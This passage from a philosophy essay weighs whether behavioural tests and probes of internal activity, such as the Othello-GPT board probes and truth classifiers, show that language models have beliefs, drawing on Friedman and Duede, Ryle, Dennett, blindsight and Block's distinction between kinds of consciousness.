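Turing answered the demand for inner evidence by pointing out that we can't look into other people's minds either. Konigsberg replies that we don't rely on behaviour alone with people, because we also know that they have nervous systems like ours, grew up as we did and share our evolutionary history. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, applies a similar argument to psychological tests. When a child passes a false-belief test, we can reasonably suppose that something happens in the child's brain like what happens in an adult's. We have some of the same support when a crow bends a straw into a tool. A language model has a very different make-up and has trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the same score supports a weaker conclusion.

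This is right about single tests, but it makes the animal case look easier than it is. Although chimpanzees have brains much like ours, researchers still disagree about whether they represent what others see. Behavioural tests can also often distinguish between processes, such as a lookup table and a model of the board, if testers know in which situations the two should produce different behaviour. Looking inside the agent is one of the best ways to find those situations.

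Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, worry about the opposite mistake, that researchers who find a pattern of activity are too quick to call it a belief. A person can accept something for practical purposes without believing it. For example, an engineer may treat a bridge as unable to carry a lorry, to be safe, while thinking that it could. Both belief and acceptance guide action, but researchers can tell them apart by varying the stakes. A belief should stay the same when a mistake would do little harm, while an acceptance may change. A classifier trained to detect whether the system treats a statement as true could give the same reading for both.

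The researcher's choice of labels can also mislead. Friedman and Duede describe a classifier that seemed to detect whether a sentence was true from a language model's activity. It had been trained only on affirmative sentences, and other researchers found that it failed on sentences with "not". It had evidently found something that correlates with truth in simple sentences. The Othello probes for black and white had a similar problem, since the network represented pieces as "mine" and "yours".

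Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show how behaviour can direct the search. Some fish produce a weak electric field and sense objects by the distortions in it. Researchers first studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. When they later watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey disturbs a small part of the field, while signals across the whole body mostly come from other fish. They then applied signals to a small area and discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that the earlier experiments had missed.

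The useless key in the grid world supports Friedman and Duede's view. The classifier's categories did not include keys, so nobody would have learned from the decoded map that the key attracted the agent. Still, they object mainly to narrow studies of an agent's internals. Researchers could train an activation probe on cases in which the stakes vary, and Friedman and Duede allow for this, though they think the examples would be hard to design. They accept that work on internals can produce important results, but doubt that it will provide the largest part of an explanation.

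Some philosophers would say that we need not look beyond how an agent would behave to know what it believes. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that to believe the ice is thin is to be disposed to skate carefully, warn other people and so on. He thought it was a mistake to look for a hidden inner event behind these dispositions. If an agent had to consult an inner instruction before every intelligent act, then choosing and applying that instruction would also be an intelligent act and would require another instruction, without end. Daniel Dennett argued in "True Believers" (1981) that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it has them and acts rationally on them.

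Ryle's argument works against the idea that all intelligent action needs inner instructions. It does not rule out that some actions depend on an inner record, and the edited Othello boards show that some do. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach also both objected in 1957 that a belief leads to no particular action without a desire. A skater who believes the ice is thin but wants to fall in will not avoid it. One would have to define the belief by the actions it produces with each possible desire, and then define the desires in the same way.

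Even if Ryle and Dennett are right about belief, evidence from inside an agent is still useful, because a disposition covers what the agent would do in many situations that nobody has tried. Someone who knows that Othello-GPT uses an internal model of the board can predict its moves on boards that no game will reach, with more confidence than its record of legal moves alone would justify. Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position, in which beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but consider the evidence about stable dispositions inconclusive.

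### Representation and experience

Editing an agent's internal activity can show that it represents something, but not that the agent is aware of it or feels anything. Yetman assumes that representations need not be conscious, and an old thermostat makes this plausible. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, controls the heating and can be wrong, as when the sun shines on it in a cold room. The strip meets the definition of an internal representation, at least minimally, but few people think the thermostat feels anything.

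Human patients provide better evidence. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a man, known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. He said that he saw nothing in one part of his visual field, yet when asked to guess, he could point to lights there with surprising accuracy. His brain carried information about the lights and used it to guide his hand, apparently without his awareness. Some researchers suspect, however, that such patients see faintly but are reluctant to call it seeing.

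Ned Block argued in 1995 that the word "consciousness" is used for two different things. One is having information available for reasoning, speech and action, and the other is what it is like to have an experience. Experiments that edit a representation bear only on the first, and only partly, because they usually test a single kind of action. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changes its moves, but the network cannot report on the board or use it for anything else. David Chalmers argued in the same year that even a complete account of how a system uses information would not explain why any experience accompanies it. If he is right, we could find the squirrel's record of the nut and steer the squirrel by changing it, and still not know whether remembering feels like anything to the squirrel.
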